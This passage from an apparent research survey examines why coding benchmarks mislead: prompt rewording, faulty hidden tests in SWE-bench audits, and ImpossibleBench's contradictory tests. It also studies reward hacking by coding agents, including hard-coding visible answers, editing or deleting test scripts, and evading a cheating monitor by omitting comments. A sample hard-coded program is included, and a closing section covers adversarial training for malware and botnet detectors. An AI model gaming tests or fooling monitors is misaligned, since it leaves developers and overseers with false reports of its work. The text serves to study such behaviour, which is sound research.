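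Many individual results can also change even when the average score drops only slightly. Vaguer wording made Claude Sonnet 4 fail 64 LiveCodeBench problems that it had solved, and solve 52 that it had failed. Its result changed on 11% of the problems, but its score fell by only about one point.

Akli and colleagues argue that many of these improvements are systematic, because some words in the original prompts lead models towards a memorised but wrong solution. They point to 69 problems on which vaguer wording helped at least two models. This overlap is weak evidence for their claim. The ten models made 411 improvements in total, and if these had fallen at random across the 1,055 problems, about 62 problems would have had two or more.

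*When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) reports much larger drops. Ambiguous descriptions reduced the share of solved tasks by 25% to 30% on average, and contradictory ones reduced GPT-4's HumanEval score from 73.8% to 6.7%. The second result is weak evidence about GPT-4's coding ability, because a contradictory prompt doesn't define a single task. If one sentence specifies the difference and another specifies the sum, code that returns the sum will fail tests written for the difference.

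*Code Roulette* (2025) also studies typos, synonyms and paraphrases, but compares the generated code instead of running tests. With many keyboard typos, similarity to the original program fell to about 0.3, though those prompts were essentially unreadable. Two very different programs can both be correct, so the similarity score measures how much a model's output varies, not how often it is wrong.

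### New requirements and unfamiliar tools

If a prompt adds a new requirement, a model that repeats the familiar solution will get it wrong. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes an automated way to create such tasks. The method changes one central piece of logic in the reference solution, keeps the function's name and arguments, and generates a matching description. GPT-5 checks that the description fits the new solution and that the task is about as hard as the original, and four experienced Python programmers review the results.

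For the list task, the changed solution might return the difference between the largest and second-largest numbers. A tester could run the model's program on both the old and new tests. If the program passed the old tests and failed the new ones, the model probably reproduced the familiar solution instead of following the changed prompt.

Tests can also keep the task the same but require unfamiliar tools. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tests models on recently released libraries that were probably absent from their training data. The models often called the libraries' functions incorrectly even when the prompt contained the exact specifications. Training on artificial examples of each library improved the results substantially.

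*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, 2026) tests coding models in five obscure programming languages, including Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many public code repositories as each of these languages. Each language can in principle express any computation, so the same problems remain solvable. But the languages are difficult by design, and even an experienced programmer would find almost any task harder in Brainfuck than in Python. A low score therefore doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the model's unfamiliarity with the language.

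### Renamed functions and variables

Renaming functions and variables seems the safest way to change a coding task, because the names don't affect a program's behaviour. Akli and colleagues measured the effects of vaguer wording and new names separately on HumanEval. By their published results, vaguer descriptions lowered the ten models' scores by an average of 3.9 points, and renaming lowered them by another 3.2. The effects varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.6 points from the vaguer wording and lost 7.3 from the renaming, while GPT-5-mini lost 5.4 from the wording and 1.9 from the renaming.

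Names can also prompt a model to recall an answer. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested how well models predict the output of existing programs, and obscuring the names generally lowered their accuracy. The researchers also changed the inputs and counted how often a model still gave the output for the old input. Models did this much less often, and in many cases never, when the names were obscured.

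Researchers often treat a drop in a model's score after renaming as evidence of memorisation. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the drop can come mostly from the grading. The study used TLA+, a language that engineers use to describe how a system may behave. A program called a model checker explores every state that a finite version of the system can reach and checks that the required properties hold. The team gave random names to the parts of 111 reference descriptions and used the model checker to confirm that the renamed versions still worked. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 28.3% of the original tasks and 18.2% of the renamed ones.

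The grader looked for certain properties by name, and in 78 of the 111 tasks the prompt left out at least one required name. In the original tasks, the model could sometimes guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`. After the renaming, the required name might be `Octvcq`, which no model could guess. Opus 4.8's score on those 78 tasks fell from 11.3% to zero.

Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by comparing their behaviour with the reference's, which they could do for 90 tasks. Opus 4.8 now scored 38.4% on the original tasks and 35.3% on the renamed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 scored 10.9% on both.

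Renaming can still make a task harder without memorisation. Bisharat and colleagues trained two copies of each of two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B, one on each half of the tasks. On tasks that a copy had not seen in this training, renaming lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points and Gemma's by 1.3, although Gemma's drop could be chance. A drop after renaming can therefore combine the effects of memorisation, unfamiliar names and faulty grading.

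In *Brittlebench* (2026), word-level changes to HumanEval prompts reduced scores almost to zero because models copied the altered words into their code, which then didn't run. A similar fault may explain part of this result. If the altered word was the function's name, the model had followed the prompt, but the tests still called the original name. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in ReCode's description changes by leaving function and variable names unchanged.

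### OpenAI's two audits

Hidden tests can require names that the prompt doesn't state, even when nobody has changed the prompt. SWE-bench takes its problems from issues that developers have resolved in open-source Python projects. The model sees the issue report and the project's code, and the grader runs tests that came with the developers' fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

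*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems in that set that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details that the prompt didn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for extra functions that the prompt didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

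In one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the prompt, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three issues together. The tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only one.

OpenAI audited problems that its model had trouble with, where faulty tests are more likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems found number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

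Models can pass a faulty test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Faulty tests can therefore give an advantage to models that saw the original fix in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July after auditing its 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. An automated filter examined the prompts, tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these under human supervision, and a researcher made the final decision, counting 200 as broken (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review, five engineers checked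 each flagged task, and 249 were counted as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there would raise the estimate.

Some of these faults make a task easier, because the tests are too lenient and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that failed all of them could score at most about 70%. The best score had reached 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or memory.

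OpenAI ran both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank. The second audit contradicted OpenAI's own recommendation, which makes a self-serving result less likely. Outside sources also provide some support. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who checked the whole set reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. Without the tasks whose main fault is lenient tests, OpenAI's two counts are about 23% and 25%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes.

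### Tests that contradict the prompt on purpose

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created such conflicts by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version, Claude changed the expected result of one test. For the list 3, 8, 5, 1, 9, a test of `spread` might expect 9 instead of 8. In the "conflicting" version, Claude kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result, so the same list would have to give both 8 and 9.

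A coding task whose tests contradict its prompt can show whether a model will abandon the specification to pass. It cannot measure coding ability, because the tests reject every program that does what the prompt asks. Zhong and colleagues told the models to put the specification first and, in their main experiments, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it. A model that correctly follows the specification or reports the conflict will therefore fail the tests. A model that passes has taken a shortcut, such as editing the tests, returning a special answer for a tested input, or counting calls so that the second call gives a different result.

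Zhong and colleagues checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running them on both the developers' fix and the unchanged code. They discarded a task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

The SWE-bench check shows only that the developers' own fix fails the altered test, so a different correct fix might pass. This matters for one-off changes, because OpenAI found that some of the original tests require details that the prompt leaves open. If the altered test only changes one of those details, a model can pass without breaking the specification. Passing the conflicting version is stronger evidence that a model broke the specification, since no ordinary function can return both 8 and 9 for the same list.

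GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Stricter prompts greatly lowered pass rates on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told models to both follow the specification and pass every test, which was impossible, so a pass there is less clearly the model's fault. But both models still passed more than 85% of the problems when the researchers removed the instruction to pass every test.

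Giving models a way to end the task and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original SWE-bench tasks. One possible reason, suggested by OpenAI's audit, is that a model that can't see the tests has to guess any unstated names they require.

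## Coding models that fit the visible tests

ImpossibleBench's tests conflict with the task specification, so a model can pass them only by taking a shortcut that violates the specification. On an ordinary coding task, a correct program can also pass, so the score on the visible tests can't show whether the model solved the task or only fitted its program to those tests.

### Four programs with the same visible score

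Suppose a model has to write `spread`, which returns the largest number in a list minus the smallest, and can see ten tests. Each test has a list of five to ten numbers. The model could simply store the ten answers:

```python
def spread(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 8, 5, 1, 9]:
        return 8
    if numbers == [12, 4, 7, 30, 5, 5]:
        return 26
    # eight more lists from the visible tests
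    return 0
```

Or it could write a general program:

```python
def spread(numbers):
    return max(numbers) - min(numbers)
```

Both pass all ten tests, and so do two less obvious programs. One uses only the first ten numbers of any list, which is enough for every visible test. The other is a genuine attempt at the task, but it has the earlier bug and crashes on a list of one number.

Suppose the grader has twenty hidden tests. A narrow set might again use lists of five to ten numbers. A wide set might use one list with a single number, four lists with two to ten numbers, and fifteen lists with thousands of numbers, with the largest and smallest late in each of these long lists.

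| Program | Visible tests passed | Narrow hidden set | Wide hidden set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored answers | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| First ten numbers only | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Honest, crashes on one number | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure the difference as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. On the wide set, the program with stored answers has a gap of 95 percentage points and the honest one a gap of 5. On the narrow set, the program that uses only ten numbers has no gap at all.

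Many benchmarks give credit only to a program that passes every test. Under that rule, all three faulty programs have a gap of 100 points on the wide set, so a program that misses one edge case scores the same as one that contains ten memorised answers.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its score without doing the task. Storing the test answers is a clear case, while forgetting that a list may have one number is an ordinary bug. The program that uses only ten numbers is harder to classify, since a model might write the same code as a deliberate shortcut or because it misread the specification.

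### How training can reward a fitted program

Reinforcement learning on test scores can't favour a general program over a fitted one that gives the same outputs on the tested inputs.

The details of the score matter too. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained models for programming contests on tasks, solutions and tests that other language models had written. A program that didn't compile earned −2. Any other program earned

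$$R = 5 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{all tests}}$$

Suppose a problem has 20 tests and the right answer is "No" in 12 of them. With partial credit, a program that always prints "No" earns 3 out of 5, while a serious attempt with a bug that affects every input earns 0. An all-or-nothing score would give both 0. Wu and colleagues chose partial credit because it gives the model more feedback and speeds up training, which helps on problems the model seldom solves completely.

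Wrong expected outputs also favour programs that fit the visible tests. If one of the 20 tests has the wrong answer, a correct program earns 4.75, and a program with a special case that returns the wrong answer for that test earns 5. X-Coder's expected outputs came from a majority vote among several solutions. In a human audit of 150 tasks from the supervised training data, 87.3% of the voted answers were right. Wu and colleagues reserved more strongly verified tasks for reinforcement learning, because wrong answers do more harm there.

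Training on these tests still improved the models. On LiveCodeBench v5, reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 64.2% to 67.5% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 60.3% to 62.9%. Those problems came from outside the synthetic training set, so fitting the training tests can't account for the gains. The study covers only self-contained contest problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial testing might curb reward hacking.

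The outcome was much worse in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Models had to solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. One file held the puzzle and a space for the answer, and another held the test. The model could rewrite both files. Because a short program can check any answer against the original puzzle, the researchers could tell exactly when a model had passed the test without solving the puzzle.

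The researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to hack. In a second experiment, they first trained the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its test, as is common practice, and about 1.2% of those were hacks. After imitation and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the puzzles, nearly always by changing the test so that it accepted anything.

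When the hacks were removed from the imitation data, the same model's hacking rate stayed near zero, and it learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked, even after imitating the data that contained hacks. The visible reward made hacking possible, but whether a model hacked depended largely on what it had learned earlier. These results come from small models in a single artificial setting, where a hack takes one line.

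In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, on contest problems with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests. The model had up to three turns per problem. The researchers used 12 hidden tests per problem and a judge model, GPT-5.4, to determine how it had earned the reward. With no penalty for cheating, 82% to 91% of the passing solutions were shortcuts. Based on the published shares, roughly half of all attempts passed the visible tests, but only 3% to 6% of all attempts were honest solutions that also passed the hidden tests.

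The researchers then subtracted a penalty for suspected cheating. Their monitor reads the model's internal activations and returns a score ψ between 0 and 1, which they multiplied by a weight λ:

$$R' = R - \lambda\psi$$

A shortcut that passes and gets the full suspicion score earns 1 − λ, and an honest failure with no suspicion earns 0. With λ at 0.5, the detected shortcut still earns more than the honest failure, and the share of passes that involved cheating stayed at 81%. With λ at 2 or 10, that share fell to between 1% and 5%.

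The type of monitor also mattered. When a detector based on word frequencies supplied the penalty, the model learned to write shortcuts the detector missed, largely by leaving out comments. By step 240, shortcuts again made up 46% of passing solutions in training, and the detector had in effect become another visible test for the model to fit. Most of these runs lasted only 120 steps, on one model and 200 training problems, so they don't show how long the better monitor would keep working.

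### Honest failures and successful shortcuts

Honest solutions can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. In the penalised models, cheating had almost disappeared, and 27% to 32% of attempts were honest solutions that passed the visible tests. Only 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests as well, so nearly half of the honest solutions that passed the visible tests failed at least one hidden test. A tester who counted every such failure as reward hacking would wrongly label about one attempt in eight as cheating.

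*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) examined individual programs to see which kind each one was. The researchers gave 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench to three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes per problem and could edit any file in its folder, which held the problem, a file for the solution, the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers had set aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

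Nine of the problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers. The table covers the other 145 problems and combines the three agents' 435 runs, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Heuristics here are programs whose method works for many inputs but not all.

| What the agent did | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
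| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hard-coded answers or changed the tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrote a heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the test script after passing | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nine programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four of them were genuine attempts to solve the problem, and each of these failed exactly one hidden test. Three were too slow, and one missed an edge case.

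The hidden tests also missed shortcuts. Six heuristics, all written by Claude, passed the visible tests, and three of them also passed the hidden tests. One kind of heuristic in the study solves small inputs by trying every possibility and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. If 0 is right for most large inputs, a handful of hidden tests may not expose the shortcut.

Another limit of the gap is that it did not reveal Gemini's one hack. Gemini edited the test script, and its edit also removed the time limit, but its gap was zero because its program was correct and would have passed anyway. Few developers would want an agent to rewrite the tests unasked.

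Hard-coding was more common on the nine problems with faulty tests. Codex did it on four of them, Claude on three and Gemini on two, compared with one, three and none, respectively, of the other 145. Some of the nine had many right answers, but the tests accepted only one, chosen arbitrarily, so a correct general solution had almost no chance of passing. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large.

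Gabor and colleagues manually reviewed the runs flagged by the hidden tests, a check for edited files or a language-model judge, but only spot-checked the rest, so their counts of hacks are lower limits. The best judges made no errors on the problems with sound tests, but this is weak evidence for choosing between judges because there were only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems.

### Confirming a hack

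Khalifa and colleagues state that passing the visible tests but failing the hidden ones is not enough to prove reward hacking. When they tested whether reward hacking carried over from the arithmetic puzzles to HumanEval, they showed the models up to three tests per task and used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, as a monitor. The monitor read the visible tests, the hidden tests and the program. It flagged programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer that could pass them but wouldn't work in general.

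| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

These are the shares of visible passes that the monitor flagged. The models had learned to cheat by changing a test file, but on HumanEval they cheated by hard-coding the visible answers. This suggests they had learned to pursue the reward through whatever shortcut was available.

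The monitor's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The monitor could therefore easily be wrong about individual programs, but its errors would have to differ greatly between the two columns to explain the rise from 4% to 41%.

### Longer programs and stronger models

SpecBench tests whether agents can build whole systems. The reference programs for its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test exercises one feature, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows. A hidden test might do both in one query and then filter the groups. The specification requires these combinations to work, and each reference program passes both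 the visible and hidden tests.

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several other models. Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's average score was between 43 and 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under each of three strategies for revising its programs.

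The gap was larger on longer tasks. For tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning an agent passed every visible test but no hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. Length is a crude predictor, though, since the fit has an R² of 0.21.

Length should matter because tests of single features cover a shrinking part of what can go wrong as a system gains features. A system with 20 features has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three. More revision didn't reliably help, because an agent can keep repairing one feature at a time without fixing the parts that the features share.

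Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that weaker models hack more. But when the visible score is always close to 100%, the gap is just the hidden failure rate:

$$\Delta \approx 1 - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

The finding then shows only that weaker models write programs that fail more hidden tests, which would be true even if none of them cheated. Longer programs would also tend to fail more hidden tests without any cheating, because honest programmers make more mistakes in larger systems.

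Some of the failures were certainly hacks. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the visible test inputs in a table of stored answers. In other cases, the features worked separately but didn't share data correctly, which could easily result from poor design. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that visible tests overstate how well large programs work, but much weaker evidence about how often agents cheat.

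### Which runs to count

Khalifa and colleagues calculate the hacking rate only among programs that pass the visible tests. They argue that a program failing those tests has neither solved the task nor exploited the reward, so including it would make an incapable model look honest. Jiang and colleagues disagree and count attempted shortcuts whether or not they work.

Counting every attempted shortcut gives a much higher rate than counting only those that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Jiang and colleagues' test data include 15,200 runs in which Qwen3-8B could edit the tests. The model tried a shortcut in 2,478 of them (16.3%), but only 333 (2.2%) met the narrower definition. EvilGenie had the same pattern on a smaller scale. On the problems with sound tests, two of Claude's three hard-coded programs failed a visible test, so the narrower count would exclude them.

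Which rate is better depends on what the tester wants to know. Only the passes matter for correcting an inflated benchmark score, but failed attempts also matter when deciding whether to trust an agent with a company's code, because a later attempt may succeed.

The instructions also affect both rates. Jiang and colleagues' original prompts told the model to pass "by any means necessary", and when the tests were read-only, the prompt said that recognising the example inputs was acceptable. The model took shortcuts in 22% of the read-only runs with that permission and 0.9% without it. When the model could edit the tests, dropping the phrase made much less difference, with a rate of 16.3% with it and 19.5% without it. But the revised prompt still told the model that it could rewrite both files, so the 19.5% doesn't measure unprompted tampering.

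The headline result in METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR handled the runs in which the model cheated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
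|---|---:|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three.

An example shows how the spread can get so wide. Suppose that on the longest tasks in a test, a model succeeds honestly in four runs out of ten, cheats in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those runs are left out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%. With the other two, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is longer than any task in the test, so estimating it means extending a curve past the data.

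Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible of the three options, though it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. That is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, as Khalifa and colleagues saw o4-mini do on the arithmetic puzzles. If cheating counts as success, the score partly measures how easy the tests are to exploit.

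### What the hidden tests have to contain

Hidden tests can separate general programs from those fitted to the visible tests only if the hidden tests' inputs are valid and every correct program passes them. Running a reference solution on both the visible and hidden tests, as Zhao and colleagues did, catches many faulty tests.

The hidden inputs also have to differ from the visible ones in ways that matter to the task. Holding out a random part of the same test set, as EvilGenie does, will catch stored answers but may miss a heuristic. A heuristic that fails on 10% of the inputs the tests are drawn from will pass ten independent hidden tests 35% of the time. If it never fails on those inputs, adding more tests won't expose it. For example, the `spread` program that uses only the first ten numbers would pass a thousand more tests on lists of five to ten numbers.

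Hidden inputs need varied answers, especially among large inputs, so that a program can't pass many tests without computing the answers. If 90% of a problem's hidden answers are "No", a program that always prints "No" passes 90% of the tests. On the wide set, the program with stored answers passes the list of one number because its default answer, 0, happens to be correct, while the program that tries to compute the answer crashes. Variety matters most for large inputs because a heuristic is most likely to fall back on a default there. Predictable kinds of input do no harm, since a model that anticipates a list of one number and handles it correctly has done part of the task.

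The tests also have to stay hidden. Developers who keep choosing the model or program that scores best on the same hidden set start fitting to it, even though no model has had access to the tests. A grader can avoid this by generating new inputs for each evaluation, or by searching for inputs that break a particular program, as CodeHacker does.

A tester can learn more by reporting results separately for each group of hidden tests. Near-copies of the visible tests help detect stored answers. For example, changing the 9 in the list 3, 8, 5, 1, 9 to 12 changes the right answer from 8 to 11. The program with stored answers returns 0, while the other three return 11. Long lists expose the program that uses only ten numbers, and a list of one number exposes the honest program's bug.

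Even this can't show whether a model wrote the ten-number program as a shortcut or by mistake. Finding out requires reading the code, and preferably the model's reasoning as well. Language-model judges did this well on EvilGenie's short contest programs, but Gabor and colleagues note that in ImpossibleBench such judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and the tasks are more complex.

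## Whether training on one kind of input protects against another

A coding model that trains on weak tests can learn to pass only those tests, and a fraud detector that trains on altered payments may likewise learn to resist only those alterations. This matters because the alterations that are fastest to generate are often impossible in practice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can alter thousands of records in seconds if it ignores the rules that define which payments are possible. Valid attacks usually take longer to run, and someone has to write the rules first. If training on examples made without these rules also protected against valid attacks, a bank could skip most of this work.

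### The training objective

Adversarial training combines a search for failures with ordinary learning. Let θ be the model's parameters, N the number of training records, $x_i$ one of those records, $y_i$ its right answer, and S the set of changes δ that the search may make. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{\delta_i\in S} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change to a record that most increases the model's loss L. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on those worst cases. Training a neural network takes about 8 to 10 times as much computation when the search is repeated throughout. Altering the training examples once, adding the altered copies to the originals and retraining takes less computation.

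To train only on valid inputs, the search for a change to a record x must stay within the set of possible records, $X_\Omega$, and the right answer y must still hold for the altered record. The search then has fewer records to choose from, so

$$\max_{\delta\in S,\; x+\delta\in X_\Omega} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y) \;\leq\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

This inequality gives some support to the method that takes less compute, because a model with a low loss on every record S allows, possible or not, also has a low loss on the possible ones. But a real attack may need larger changes than S allows. PGD also returns one high-loss record per example instead of checking all of S, so training may correct the model on that record and leave failures on other, valid records.

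### Text, botnets and malware

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on seven data sets, none of them about card fraud. Three contain short texts, three contain traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and one contains Windows malware.

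The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones. The largest gap was for malware, where PGD took 0.002 seconds per example and AIMED, a realistic attack, took 45.3. AIMED edits the program file itself and runs each version on an isolated machine to check that it still works. At those speeds, 1,500 examples take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

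The table shows the percentage of attacked examples that each model classified correctly. The training examples that took little compute to generate came from DeepWordBug for text and from PGD for botnets and malware. The realistic ones came from TextFooler for text, FENCE for botnets and AIMED for malware.

| Task and realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
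|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| News topics, PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
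| Malware, AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

On text, training on unrealistic examples gave some protection, but always less than training on realistic ones. DeepWordBug changes single characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms. Training on TextFooler examples also helped against PWWS, so protection can carry over between valid attacks, at least when they work in similar ways.

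The text results provide little evidence about invalid inputs, because a misspelt review is valid. People make typing errors, and the reviewer's opinion is still clear. Dyrmishi and colleagues class the misspelt examples as unrealistic partly because a proofreading service caught 87.4% of them, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's.

The botnet results are a better test. Training on either PGD's or FENCE's altered records stopped every FENCE attack, even though none of PGD's records satisfied the known rules for network traffic and all of FENCE's did. PGD training also did less damage to the model's ranking of ordinary traffic. On Virut, the chance that the detector ranked a random botnet record above a random normal one fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after PGD training and to 71.9% after FENCE training. But as in TabularBench, the attacks started from only one class, so the scores don't show how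 many normal connections the retrained detectors flag.

On malware, training on examples that took little compute to make barely helped. The gain from PGD training was about six files out of roughly 1,070. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so the researchers made the examples against a neural network and then retrained the forest on them. Those examples may never have fooled the forest. But MoEvA2, the evolutionary search, doesn't need gradients and did no better, at 75.8%. All its altered records obeyed the researchers' rules for malware features, which suggests that satisfying an incomplete list of rules is not enough to make an example useful.

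Dyrmishi and colleagues also quadrupled the number of easily generated examples for text and malware and saw no lasting improvement. They conclude that if such examples don't help on a small scale, they never will. Two kinds of task are too few to show that this always holds, but it is still sensible to run a small trial before a large one.

### Why the cheap examples worked on botnets

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by the direction and size of the changes. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They measured size relative to the data:

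$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is distance, $x$ is the original, $\hat{x}$ is the altered version, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest genuine example that the model correctly assigns to the class the attacker wants to imitate. The ranges below cover two of the text data sets and all three botnets.

| Task | Cosine similarity of cheap and realistic changes | Size of cheap changes | Size of realistic changes |
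|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text | 0.89–0.92 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Botnets | 0.88–0.97 | 0.06–0.13 | 0.09–0.54 |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

This explanation fits the malware result. AIMED moves records much further than PGD and in a different direction, so training on PGD's examples doesn't cover the region AIMED reaches. The reported distances may be unreliable, though, because MoEvA2's published standard deviation is 629, which is impossible for a few thousand distances that average 0.02.

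Training on PGD's examples may have worked so much better on botnets than training on DeepWordBug's did on text because PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same field, the number of bytes sent through port 443. If the botnet model's main weakness was its treatment of that field, training on either attack's examples would correct it. TextFooler's examples were spread more widely than DeepWordBug's, so DeepWordBug's missed many of the text model's weak points. This explanation is more convincing than one based on the direction and size of the changes, because the similarities in direction are almost the same for botnets and text, and the sizes match more closely on text.

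Before choosing a method, a bank could run a valid attack on a few hundred frauds and see whether it changes the same fields as PGD does.

A newer malware study, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), found even less overlap. It tested a detector that converts each program file into an image and learns from 500 newly labelled files every month. The study attacked the detector with PGD, which changes pixels even if no working program could produce the resulting image, and with MalGuise, which adds instructions to the file without changing what the program does. PGD fooled the original detector every time, and MalGuise fooled it 13% of the time.

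Training detectors on PGD inputs cut PGD's success rate to as low as 3.2%, but did not consistently protect them against MalGuise. At two of the three false-alarm rates tested, nearly all the PGD-trained detectors did about as badly against MalGuise as the original detector, or worse. Training on MalGuise inputs cut MalGuise's success rate to 5.1% but left PGD's at 100%. The failure to protect against PGD matters much less than the failure to protect against MalGuise, because an attacker has to submit a program that runs.

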